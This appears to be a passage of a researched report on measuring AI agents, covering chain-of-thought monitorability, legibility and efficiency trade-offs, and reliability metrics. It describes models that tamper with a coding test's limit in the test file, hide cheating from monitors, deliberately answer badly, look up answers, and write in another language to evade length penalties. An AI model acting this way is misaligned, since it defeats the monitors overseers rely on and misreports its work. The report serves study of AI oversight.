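If the monitor clears 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, a true positive rate of 0.71 gives a score of about 0.62. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when it didn't, so the monitor can't do well just by noticing which prompts contain a hint. They also test the monitor on examples where the model mentions the hint but picks the hinted answer for unrelated reasons. Their monitors rarely flagged these.

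The minimum is closest to the truth when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint. If this base rate is zero, the hint must have caused every hinted answer, so the evaluator knows the correct label for each run. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

### Reading the reasoning compared with reading the actions

Averaged over the whole suite, monitors given only the reasoning, without the tool calls or the answer, did much better than those given only the actions. Monitors given the full run generally did best. Blockchain News cites 2025 research in which monitors detected 95% of misbehavior from the reasoning, compared with 60% from final outputs alone. The article gives no false alarm rates, so these figures are not g-mean² scores. If both monitors had cleared 90% of honest runs, they would have scored about 0.86 and 0.54. Final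 outputs also leave out tool calls, so a monitor given all of an agent's actions might catch more than 60%.

What the monitor sees can also change which model looks more interpretable. Among the models Guan and colleagues tested without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest when monitors read the reasoning but relatively high when they saw only its answers. OpenAI found a similar reversal in September 2026, when it ran an expanded suite with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter, but its actions revealed more. Astra generally scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw the full run.

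The test with a patient's guess shows both parts of the reversal. The guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, and its reasoning tended to justify them on other grounds, but its final answers mentioned the guess more often than Sol's did. OpenAI considers the more frequent mentions a real improvement. After reading the runs, it discounts some of Astra's other gains. In an environment that tests whether agents get permission before acting, most of the difference between Astra and Sol came from two Sol runs that the monitor had misjudged.

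These comparisons cover few companies. An evaluator needs the full text of the reasoning to test it, but many developers show outsiders only a summary. Guan and colleagues excluded the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models for this reason. They also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may be better at reading text by other OpenAI models.

A broad suite of evaluations makes it easier to notice when a model's reasoning has become less informative. The researchers trained one model to write uninformative reasoning, and its average score dropped sharply. When they trained another not to mention three topics, its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, so anyone running just a few of them could easily have missed the decline.

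### How many test items survive

An intervention test works only on items where the intervention changes the model's behavior. If a hint has no effect, a monitor has no influence to detect. The original study kept every item on which the hinted answer became more common, but with a limited number of runs, that happens by chance on nearly half of the items where the hint has no effect.

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the tests and introduced a stricter rule. They run each item 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and randomly assign 18 runs of each kind to a selection group and 12 to a scoring group. An item qualifies only if the increase in the selection group is more than 1.96 times its standard error. They calculate the score from the scoring group, because using the same runs for both steps would favor items that qualified by luck and exaggerate the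 intervention's effect. They do not report a test if fewer than 10% of its items have a measurable effect.

The rule is demanding with so few runs. If a model gives the hinted answer in 4 of 18 runs without the hint, it must give that answer in at least 10 of 18 runs with the hint for the item to be kept. Nine runs would give a ratio of 1.8, which is too low, and ten would give 2.2.

The change corrected at least one misleading result. A test of whether a model deliberately answers badly had seemed to show that the model's reasoning became less revealing late in training. By then the model had almost stopped giving deliberately bad answers, and the score reflected chance differences on the remaining items. Under the new rule, too few items qualify after about step 600 to report the test. Other developers have started to use the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the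 same two-stage filter to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, and finds them equal on the process tests and on a set of science questions with encoded hints.

In August 2026, outside researchers who had worked with the released tests reported that the filter leaves little data. They tried the hint test on three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 19% to 24% of the 90 problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, qualified, as did 16% to 17% of the 445 science questions in GPQA. Only 3% to 5% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark qualified, which is below the reporting threshold. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the runs, only 7 AIME problems qualified every time for the 14-billion-parameter model.

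Different problems also qualify for different models, so two scores on "AIME" may come from largely different questions. Evaluators could compare only the problems that qualify for both models, but few would remain. If each model kept a random 20% of the 90 problems, the two models would have about four in common. A stronger hint would help more problems qualify, though a hint that sways one model may hardly affect another.

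OpenAI's April change predates this critique and addresses only part of it. Separating selection from scoring makes the remaining items more trustworthy, and the 10% threshold keeps the weakest results out of reports. But the stricter rule also removes more items and doesn't ensure that two models are tested on the same set. A small difference between two models on an intervention test is therefore still weak evidence.

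### "Impossible" tasks with honest solutions

The August critique found a different problem in the coding tasks. To make a task impossible, the released test sets a limit by dividing the length or running time of a known solution by a random factor. This assumes that the known solution is close to the shortest or fastest possible, but programmers usually write for readability. In one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93 characters.

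The test would count that run as cheating, and a monitor that correctly found nothing wrong would lose credit. The critics recreated the tasks and read every run that passed. In one version with time limits, 14 of 125 runs passed, all honestly, so a monitor had no cheating to detect. On the tasks with length limits, monitors' scores rose by about 17 points when the critics counted only the clearest cases as cheating.

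Tighter limits can also make it unclear what counts as cheating. One task allowed 20 characters for a program whose known solution had 456. The model treated the limit as a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a genuine solution within the new limit. The critics lean toward calling this cheating, though they find some of the models' arguments for such changes fairly convincing. A user would probably want the agent to ask before changing the limit, but the task gives it no way to do so.

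The April change doesn't affect these tasks, because it filters only intervention tests. In the original study, Guan and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguous labels were the main difficulty with outcome-property tests, and they removed some unclear cases from two other environments.

The critics nevertheless want more outcome-property tests, since only these measure whether a monitor can catch harmful behavior. A model might readily mention a professor's hint but not mention tampering with a test. Guan and colleagues see more value in the harmless cases. They expect to have fewer bad runs for testing monitors as models misbehave less often, and they found that scores on neutral tests gave some indication of scores on misbehavior.

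## What interpretability costs in compute and capability

An agent whose work people can follow may need more compute, or succeed less often, than one whose work they can't. Researchers argued about this trade-off before language-model agents existed, and many believed that the most accurate models had to be opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this a myth, particularly for structured data, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests.

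### Rudin's argument and what carries over to agents

One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age, sex and past offenses is equally accurate. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

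Interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions.

Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

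Her claim about accuracy doesn't transfer directly to agents, because bug reports and customer messages aren't tables with meaningful columns, and no short list of rules can do an agent's work. The power-grid lesson still applies, since traces from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard revealed that some agents had looked up the answers. Her objection to separate explanations applies in part. A model uses its own chain of thought as input as it continues, so that text isn't the product of a second model, but it leaves out some of the model's computation.

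### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a trade-off between accuracy and legibility in language models. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

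To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained the larger model in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then learned from both, and the cycle repeated. By the end, accuracy had improved, and people could check the helpful solutions just as well as they could check solutions from before training. But accuracy was still lower than with training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracy as 60% with the verifier method and 80% with training for correctness alone.

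Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other rewrites those solutions in a form that is easier to check. In their tests, the solver alone scored 57.0%, the pair 56.9%, and a single model trained for both goals 22.3%. The models were small, and they did not measure whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

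The second model has to keep the solver's answer but not its method. Its proof may help someone check whether the answer is right, but it isn't a reliable account of how the solver reached that answer. Using the second model also adds a model call to every task.

### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

Developers can also make a model easier to interpret by letting it use more tokens to reason. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, as measured by g-mean². To see how this interacts with model size, they trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. They gave each model the same reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results, and then ran each one at many levels of reasoning effort.

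On standard tests of science, math and programming, a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match the average score of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was much easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations instead of the text.

The drawback is that it uses more compute. The compute needed to generate text is roughly proportional to a model's size times the number of tokens. If a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens and one with 20 billion needs 8,000, the smaller model uses 60% more compute (20 × 8,000 against 100 × 1,000).

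A developer could instead use the extra compute to let the large model reason for longer. Compared with that, switching to the small model slightly reduces capability but greatly increases monitorability. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability, so anyone quoting such a tax should specify which they mean.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the small model might lose more on unfamiliar work. They also didn't consider how long users would have to wait.

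Asking a model follow-up questions may take less compute than having it reason at length on every run. After the model had answered, Guan and colleagues asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and showed the monitor the reasoning it wrote in response. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies. A company could limit such questions to runs that looked suspicious. These results are preliminary.

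### Training models to use fewer tokens

Developers also have a strong incentive to shorten reasoning, because they pay for every token. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three methods:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off any response at a fixed length, so responses that are already short face no pressure.
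- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any deviation from it.
- **Group length penalty** rewards correct responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They measured faithfulness with the normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues used for explanations, here applied to the reasoning text.

| Method and model | Reasoning shortened by | Gain before | Gain after |
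|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune, Olmo3-7B | 29% | 38.4% | No reduction |
| ThinkPrune, Qwen3-8B | 42% | 29.8% | No reduction |
| Group length penalty, Qwen3-8B | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| L1, Olmo3-7B | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Group length penalty, Qwen3-4B | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and setting. This was mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which made them harder to predict however well they explained themselves, and less because explanations were missing. For example, before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on blood glucose. After L1 training with a medium budget, glucose was still the main factor in its stated reasoning, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. The gain on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

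Monitors that looked for a specific influence lost less. When a model adjusted its advice to suit a user's views, g-mean² never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favor answer A, most losses were 0.1 or less, but the tightest L1 budget, 512 tokens, led to losses above 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, while Qwen3-4B more often presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. None of these tests involved complex agent tasks, so they don't show what happens when a model has to explain a long series of tool calls.

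Other studies reach different conclusions about length penalties, partly because they define faithfulness differently. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that faithfulness rose as reasoning became shorter. In its test, the model receives a hint, and its reasoning counts as faithful only if the model states that its answer depends on the hint. An earlier paper found that faithfulness fell, but it measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words that refer to the hint, such as "professor". Under that method, reasoning counts as faithful even if the model writes that it should ignore the professor and then gives the professor's answer. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* largely reproduced the earlier results when it used the keyword search.

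Training with a length penalty also reduced the model's capability. When asked to count spelling mistakes in a long text, the original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The model trained with the penalty sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy was 84%.

MacDermott, Wei and colleagues found that length penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability after controlling for accuracy. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, some of the models in that study avoided a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese. A length penalty can therefore make reasoning unreadable to the user without making it much shorter.

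### Recovering readability after compression

Some of the loss is reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B first to shorten its reasoning and then to make it more informative. They scored readability from 0 to 4 by combining the legibility and coverage ratings developed by Emmons and colleagues. The table shows the results after 200 steps of compression. The scores after repair are calculated from the share of the loss that the researchers report recovering.

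| Questions | Original | Compressed | After repair | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 73% |

The repair recovered more than half of the loss on GPQA-Diamond but less than a quarter on AIME. Both training stages used GPQA questions, so the AIME result may be a better estimate of recovery on unfamiliar tasks.

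The repair method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward is

reward = log P(o | z) − log (average of P(o | zₖ) over all the reasoning samples zₖ)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.4 across all the samples, the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. Generic text that would fit any output gets no reward. A penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning makes the model less likely to develop a private code.

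The same method raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4% in a coding model that the researchers had trained to cheat and hide it. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Another version of the model, rewarded only for writing more, produced about as much text, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. Extra tokens therefore help a monitor only if they contain information about what the model is doing.

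A gentler form of compression changes how the model writes its reasoning but keeps all the steps. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) turns phrases that recur in reasoning into single tokens. The token savings are modest, but the text remains readable. The tests covered only mathematics, and one model became less accurate.

### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning models replace some or all written reasoning steps with internal numerical states. This could save many tokens, but it removes the text that a monitor would read.

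*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that researchers could often decode a correct line of reasoning from these states when the model's answer was right, but less readily when it was wrong. This seriously limits the use of decoding to investigate failures. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It found that the states have a structure similar to that of written reasoning, and that adjusting them along directions identified by the analysis could improve performance.

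Similar structure alone is weak evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had attributed to latent reasoning also appear in comparison models without the mechanism, and even in untrained models. Experiments that change the latent states are more convincing because they test whether a pattern influences the answer. But they don't yet give an ordinary reader anything as convenient as a written trace.

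### Whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result and not the explanation, so in principle a model could learn to leave out anything that doesn't help it succeed. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during the training of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early, then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through Codex Max's training. Monitorability rose and fell largely with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at that scale, but two training runs can't rule out a decline in later models.

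*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that improvements in monitorability during reinforcement learning depend strongly on the training data. These improvements didn't come from models relying more on their written reasoning, so a higher monitorability score doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning contributes more to the answer.

Training can affect a model's written reasoning even when developers never reward or penalize it directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that makers of open models also commonly shape the reasoning deliberately, by training on selected examples and incentivizing readable writing. A trace may therefore be easy to read partly because the model was trained to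 write that way.

GPT-6 Astra is a less reassuring case. It generally scored lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol when monitors saw the full run. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports a significant gap at most output lengths, so Astra's shorter output can't fully explain it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because the models may differ in other ways. Astra's low token use made it relatively cheap on the Artificial Analysis coding index, but buyers also get reasoning that is harder to monitor.

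### What outsiders can measure when they see only summaries

Outside researchers can't make most of these measurements on models whose providers release only summaries of the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind could rate the original reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had to exclude.

Rating a summary of the model's reasoning, rather than the reasoning itself, would partly measure whatever wrote the summary. A summary might turn confused reasoning into clear prose, or omit the sentence that revealed why the model acted as it did. Customers can see from their bills when a new model uses fewer tokens, but they can't check how much harder its reasoning is to read. They can still test monitors that read only the agent's actions, but those are usually weaker.

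## Whether the four axes are really separate

Training a model to reason more briefly makes it cheaper to run and can make its reasoning harder to follow, so scores on resource efficiency and interpretability can change together. Scores can be correlated even when the axes measure different things, just as taller people tend to be heavier although weight can't be calculated from height. Two measures of an agent may share part of a formula, or they may have unrelated formulas and still be correlated across agents.

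The four axes clearly differ in meaning, since an agent could always succeed and still be extremely expensive and reason in ways nobody can follow. The formulas used to measure them overlap more. Cost per success divides by the success rate, so reporting both in a table counts success twice, whereas cost per attempt doesn't include the success rate. Most of the overlap is between accuracy and the measures of reliability.

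### Reliability scores that rise with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this isn't true of all the formulas. Outcome consistency starts from the variance of pass-or-fail results, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p, and compares it with 0.25, the largest value it can have:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The score must approach 1 as the success rate on every task approaches either 100% or 0%. The first version of the formula divided by p(1 − p) to remove this dependence on accuracy. The corrected formula no longer makes this adjustment, although the final paper's appendix still describes the score as adjusted.

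The Brier score and the calibration score can also rise with accuracy alone. If an agent reports 100% confidence after every run, both scores equal its success rate.

Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task, always reports 90% confidence, and loses a tenth of its successes when conditions change. An upgrade raises its success rate from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else, so its consistency scores for actions and spending stay at 0.75.

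| | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Calibration | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Overall reliability rises by 0.15, nearly the 0.18 gap between the best and worst of the 15 agents in the Princeton study. The agent's users do get fewer surprises, but the success rate already reflects that improvement. Greater capability can also lower outcome consistency, which would have fallen from 0.64 to zero if the same agent's success rate had risen from 10% to 50%.

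Something close to this happens with real agents. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives an accuracy of 20.5%, a calibration score of 0.33 and a Brier score of 0.38. An agent with that accuracy would get the same two scores if it reported 88% confidence after every run. If its accuracy rose to 79.5% and its confidence stayed the same, it would score 0.92 and 0.83. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page gives an accuracy of 79.5% and scores of 0.89 and 0.84. The difference in accuracy alone would therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the two models on these measures. GPT-5.5 is, however, much better at giving its successes higher confidence than its failures, with a discrimination score of 0.72 against 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku.

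Outcome consistency can be adjusted for accuracy across a whole benchmark by asking how far an agent has moved towards 1 from (2p̄ − 1)², the minimum for its average success rate p̄:

adjusted consistency = (C_out − (2p̄ − 1)²) / (1 − (2p̄ − 1)²)

The adjusted score is 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task and 1 for an agent that always fails the same tasks. The adjustment lowers Claude 3 Haiku's score on GAIA from 0.84 to 0.64 and moves it from a tie for first place to eleventh.

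### Few successes, few failures and selected runs

The robustness ratio removes the effect of overall accuracy, but a weak agent's score then depends on very few successes. Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97. Claude 3 Haiku lost points only on the new data formats, where its score of 0.938 is consistent with 15 successes instead of 16. GPT-5.5's score of 0.919 on the same test is consistent with 57 successes instead of 62.

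Capping the ratio at 1 adds a bias against weak agents. Suppose a change in conditions has no effect, and a new round of tests is equally likely to produce three fewer successes, the same number or three more. An agent that started with 16 successes would get a capped ratio of 13/16, 1 or 1, which averages 0.94. An agent that started with 62 would average 0.98. The weaker agent looks less robust even though the change affected neither.

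Discrimination has the opposite problem, because a good agent has few failures to compare with its successes. If no runs fail, the score can't be calculated. If 5 of 78 independent runs fail, an agent with random confidence ratings will score between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of tests. With 39 failures, that range narrows to between about 0.37 and 0.63.

Emmons and colleagues rate legibility and coverage only on correct answers, so the traces they rate depend on how capable the agent is. Suppose an agent's reasoning averages 3.9 out of 4 on easy tasks and 3.5 on hard ones. If it solves 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, its score is 3.86. If a better version solves 50 more of the hard tasks and writes in the same way, its score falls to 3.74. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both solve would avoid this, but it would leave out the tasks that only the better agent solves.

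### Correlations across 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues plot their measures against accuracy. The correlations below come from the scores in Princeton's table of 15 agents, averaged over GAIA and τ-bench.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.93 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Consistency, overall | 0.54 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
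| Robustness, overall | 0.31 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |

With 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance, and several agents come from the same model families, which weakens the evidence further. The correlation for outcome consistency is also hard to interpret, because the formula for outcome consistency is U-shaped and a linear correlation misses much of that dependence.

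The correlation of 0.92 may overstate how closely reliability and accuracy are related, because of how overall reliability is calculated. It is the average of three scores, and one of them, the Brier score, varies far more than the other two, consistency and robustness. The Brier score runs from 0.43 to 0.84, while robustness runs only from 0.84 to 0.99. Overall reliability therefore mostly follows the Brier score, which depends more on accuracy than the other two do. On Princeton's GAIA table, the correlation is lower, at about 0.76.

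One concern in an outside review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, is that the reliability metrics may double-count related properties. For example, consistent agents might also be better calibrated. In the current table, overall consistency and calibration have a correlation of only about 0.41. But calibration and the Brier score correlate at 0.99, so treating them as separate evidence is double-counting. Of these two, the overall reliability score includes only the Brier score, which avoids the problem.

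The GAIA results by difficulty are better evidence that robustness is separate. Agents had lower accuracy on harder questions, but their robustness to faults and new formats stayed fairly stable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this kind of robustness may depend more on a model's design or training than on its ability to reason about a task. However, most agents scored near the maximum on both robustness tests, which weakens the argument.

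### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already raised a similar question about safety tests for chat models. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks and applied principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that varied most between models. They used each model's value on this combination as its capability score. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

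MT-Bench, which grades conversations to test how well a model meets human preferences, correlated 78.7% with the capability score. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, correlated 62.1%. A typical capability benchmark in the set would correlate about 84%, so MT-Bench was almost as closely tied to capability as the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting gain as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

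Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, but they caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their capability score came from separate benchmarks, whereas the Princeton table compares accuracy and reliability on the same tasks, so chance variation in those runs can affect both measures.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) repeats the exercise with safety benchmarks for agents and finds that how closely scores track capability depends on the metric. In R-Judge, a model reads traces and decides whether each is safe. Among 20 models, balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe traces and its accuracy on unsafe ones, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe traces judged safe, had a correlation of only 0.16, even though the models and traces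 were the same. The lower correlation doesn't make specificity the better safety measure, because a model that calls every trace safe gets a perfect score.

The audit also shows that such correlations are unstable when few models are tested. Across 18 models, the correlation between specificity on R-Judge and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was 0.02. Across seven models it was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off.

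### What a single capability scale means

Scores on different capability benchmarks are also closely correlated. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken several of them to estimate how hard each one is. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. These correlations may make separate axes seem unnecessary.

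Other analyses also find one dominant factor, but its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, although in its wider set, a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost unrelated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three distinguishable factors and another in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation.

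These percentages sound more decisive than they are. If b tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component explains

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

of the variance. For the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, with an average correlation of 0.675, this gives 70%, very close to the 70.8% they found. But with only two measures and a correlation of 0.43, the figure for accuracy and outcome consistency, the first component would still explain about 72%. Two measures can therefore share a large first component even when one is a poor guide to the other.

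Progress over time inflates the correlations too. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, and scores within a year typically vary by five points. If the average on both rises from 20% to 80% over four yearly generations, the correlation across all the models would be about 0.95. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks that span long periods, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The warning also applies to the Princeton agents, whose release dates span more than two years.

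The index shows that different kinds of task performance tend to improve together, which helps a buyer guess how an agent will do on an untested task. But because the index uses only benchmark scores, even a perfect single factor would not show whether the four axes are separate. Success rates can't show, for example, whether resource-efficient agents are also easy to understand. Even among benchmarks, the general factor leaves some variation unexplained. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that removing this factor leaves a pattern associated with Anthropic's Claude models.

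Little evidence covers all four axes, partly because few evaluations score interpretability. However, some results suggest that the axes don't reduce to a single scale. On software bugs that every model fixed, some models used far more tokens than others, and GPT-6 Astra was generally harder to monitor than its less capable predecessor.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, unless that accuracy is 100%. An agent that succeeds on every run is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. In their Appendix B, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that developers should therefore improve accuracy and let reliability follow. They accept that this holds at 100% accuracy, and compare it to how a classifier that never errs treats all groups equally well.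 But they consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

The more accurate agents are, the less they can differ in this way. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can range from 0.36 to 1. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. The objection is therefore nearly right about consistency for a narrow task that agents almost always complete, though not about how much harm the rare failures do. It is much weaker for varied paid work such as the Remote Labor Index projects, most of which Claude Fable 5.2 still fails.

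The reply is a larger concession than necessary, because the objection works only for measures calculated from the same successes and failures as accuracy. Perfect accuracy on a benchmark guarantees consistency only on that benchmark's tasks, as worded in the test. The agent may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently or a web page contains hidden instructions. Its accuracy also doesn't determine its cost or how readable its trace is.

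### Comparing agents at matched accuracy

A better way to test whether the axes are separate is to compare agents with the same accuracy. If reliability measured the same thing as accuracy, their reliability scores should also match. Three agents in Princeton's combined table have accuracy close to 50%.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Brier score | Robustness to rewording |
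|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The most accurate of the three is the least reliable overall. The agent with the best overall reliability has the worst outcome consistency, so the components of reliability also rank the agents differently. On GAIA, a larger group of six agents has accuracy between 25.7% and 34.4%. Their overall reliability ranges from 0.72 to 0.82, more than half of the full range across all 15 agents.

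These comparisons are suggestive, but some differences may be noise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, have nearly equal accuracy on τ-bench but discrimination scores 0.20 apart. Each model had only about 15 failed runs, so even a gap that large could be due to chance.

A purpose-built test would use agents released at about the same time and run them on the same tasks. It would match the agents on accuracy using one set of runs and measure reliability on another. Otherwise, an agent that was lucky in its ordinary runs would look both more accurate and less robust, because the robustness ratio would divide by its inflated accuracy. Evaluators would also need to check that the agents succeed on tasks of similar difficulty, since two agents can both reach 50% by solving different tasks.

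Matching doesn't show whether a developer can improve one property without the other. The most direct way to find out is to change an agent and measure both. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in agents, finds that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. If a change like that leaves the success rate unchanged, the two properties are separable in practice, even if they correlate strongly across models on a leaderboard.

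## Combining the axes into a ranking or a decision

Four common methods for comparing agents that differ on several axes are weighted averages, minimum thresholds, Pareto frontiers and rank aggregation. The three new agents below are invented and scored from 0 to 1 on each axis, where higher is always better.

| Agent | Performance | Efficiency | Robustness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
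| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The table lists the weights in the order of the axes above.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.663 | **0.700** |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.710 | **0.720** | 0.680 |
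| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.05 / 0.05 | **0.805** | 0.735 | 0.690 |

Each agent wins once, but B's win is fragile because moving 0.02 of the weight from efficiency to performance puts A ahead, 0.722 to 0.719.

Weights are easier to judge when converted to dollars. Suppose performance is the success rate and efficiency is 1 − cost/$2. The agents' efficiency scores then correspond to costs of $1.40, $0.40 and $1.00 per task. Under equal weights, one percentage point of success is worth 2 cents per task, so a success is worth $2. Under the other two sets of weights, it is worth $6 and $16. A company that knows how much money a completed task saves can tell which of these values is closest, but one that knows only that "performance matters most" can't, because that description fits at least two of them.

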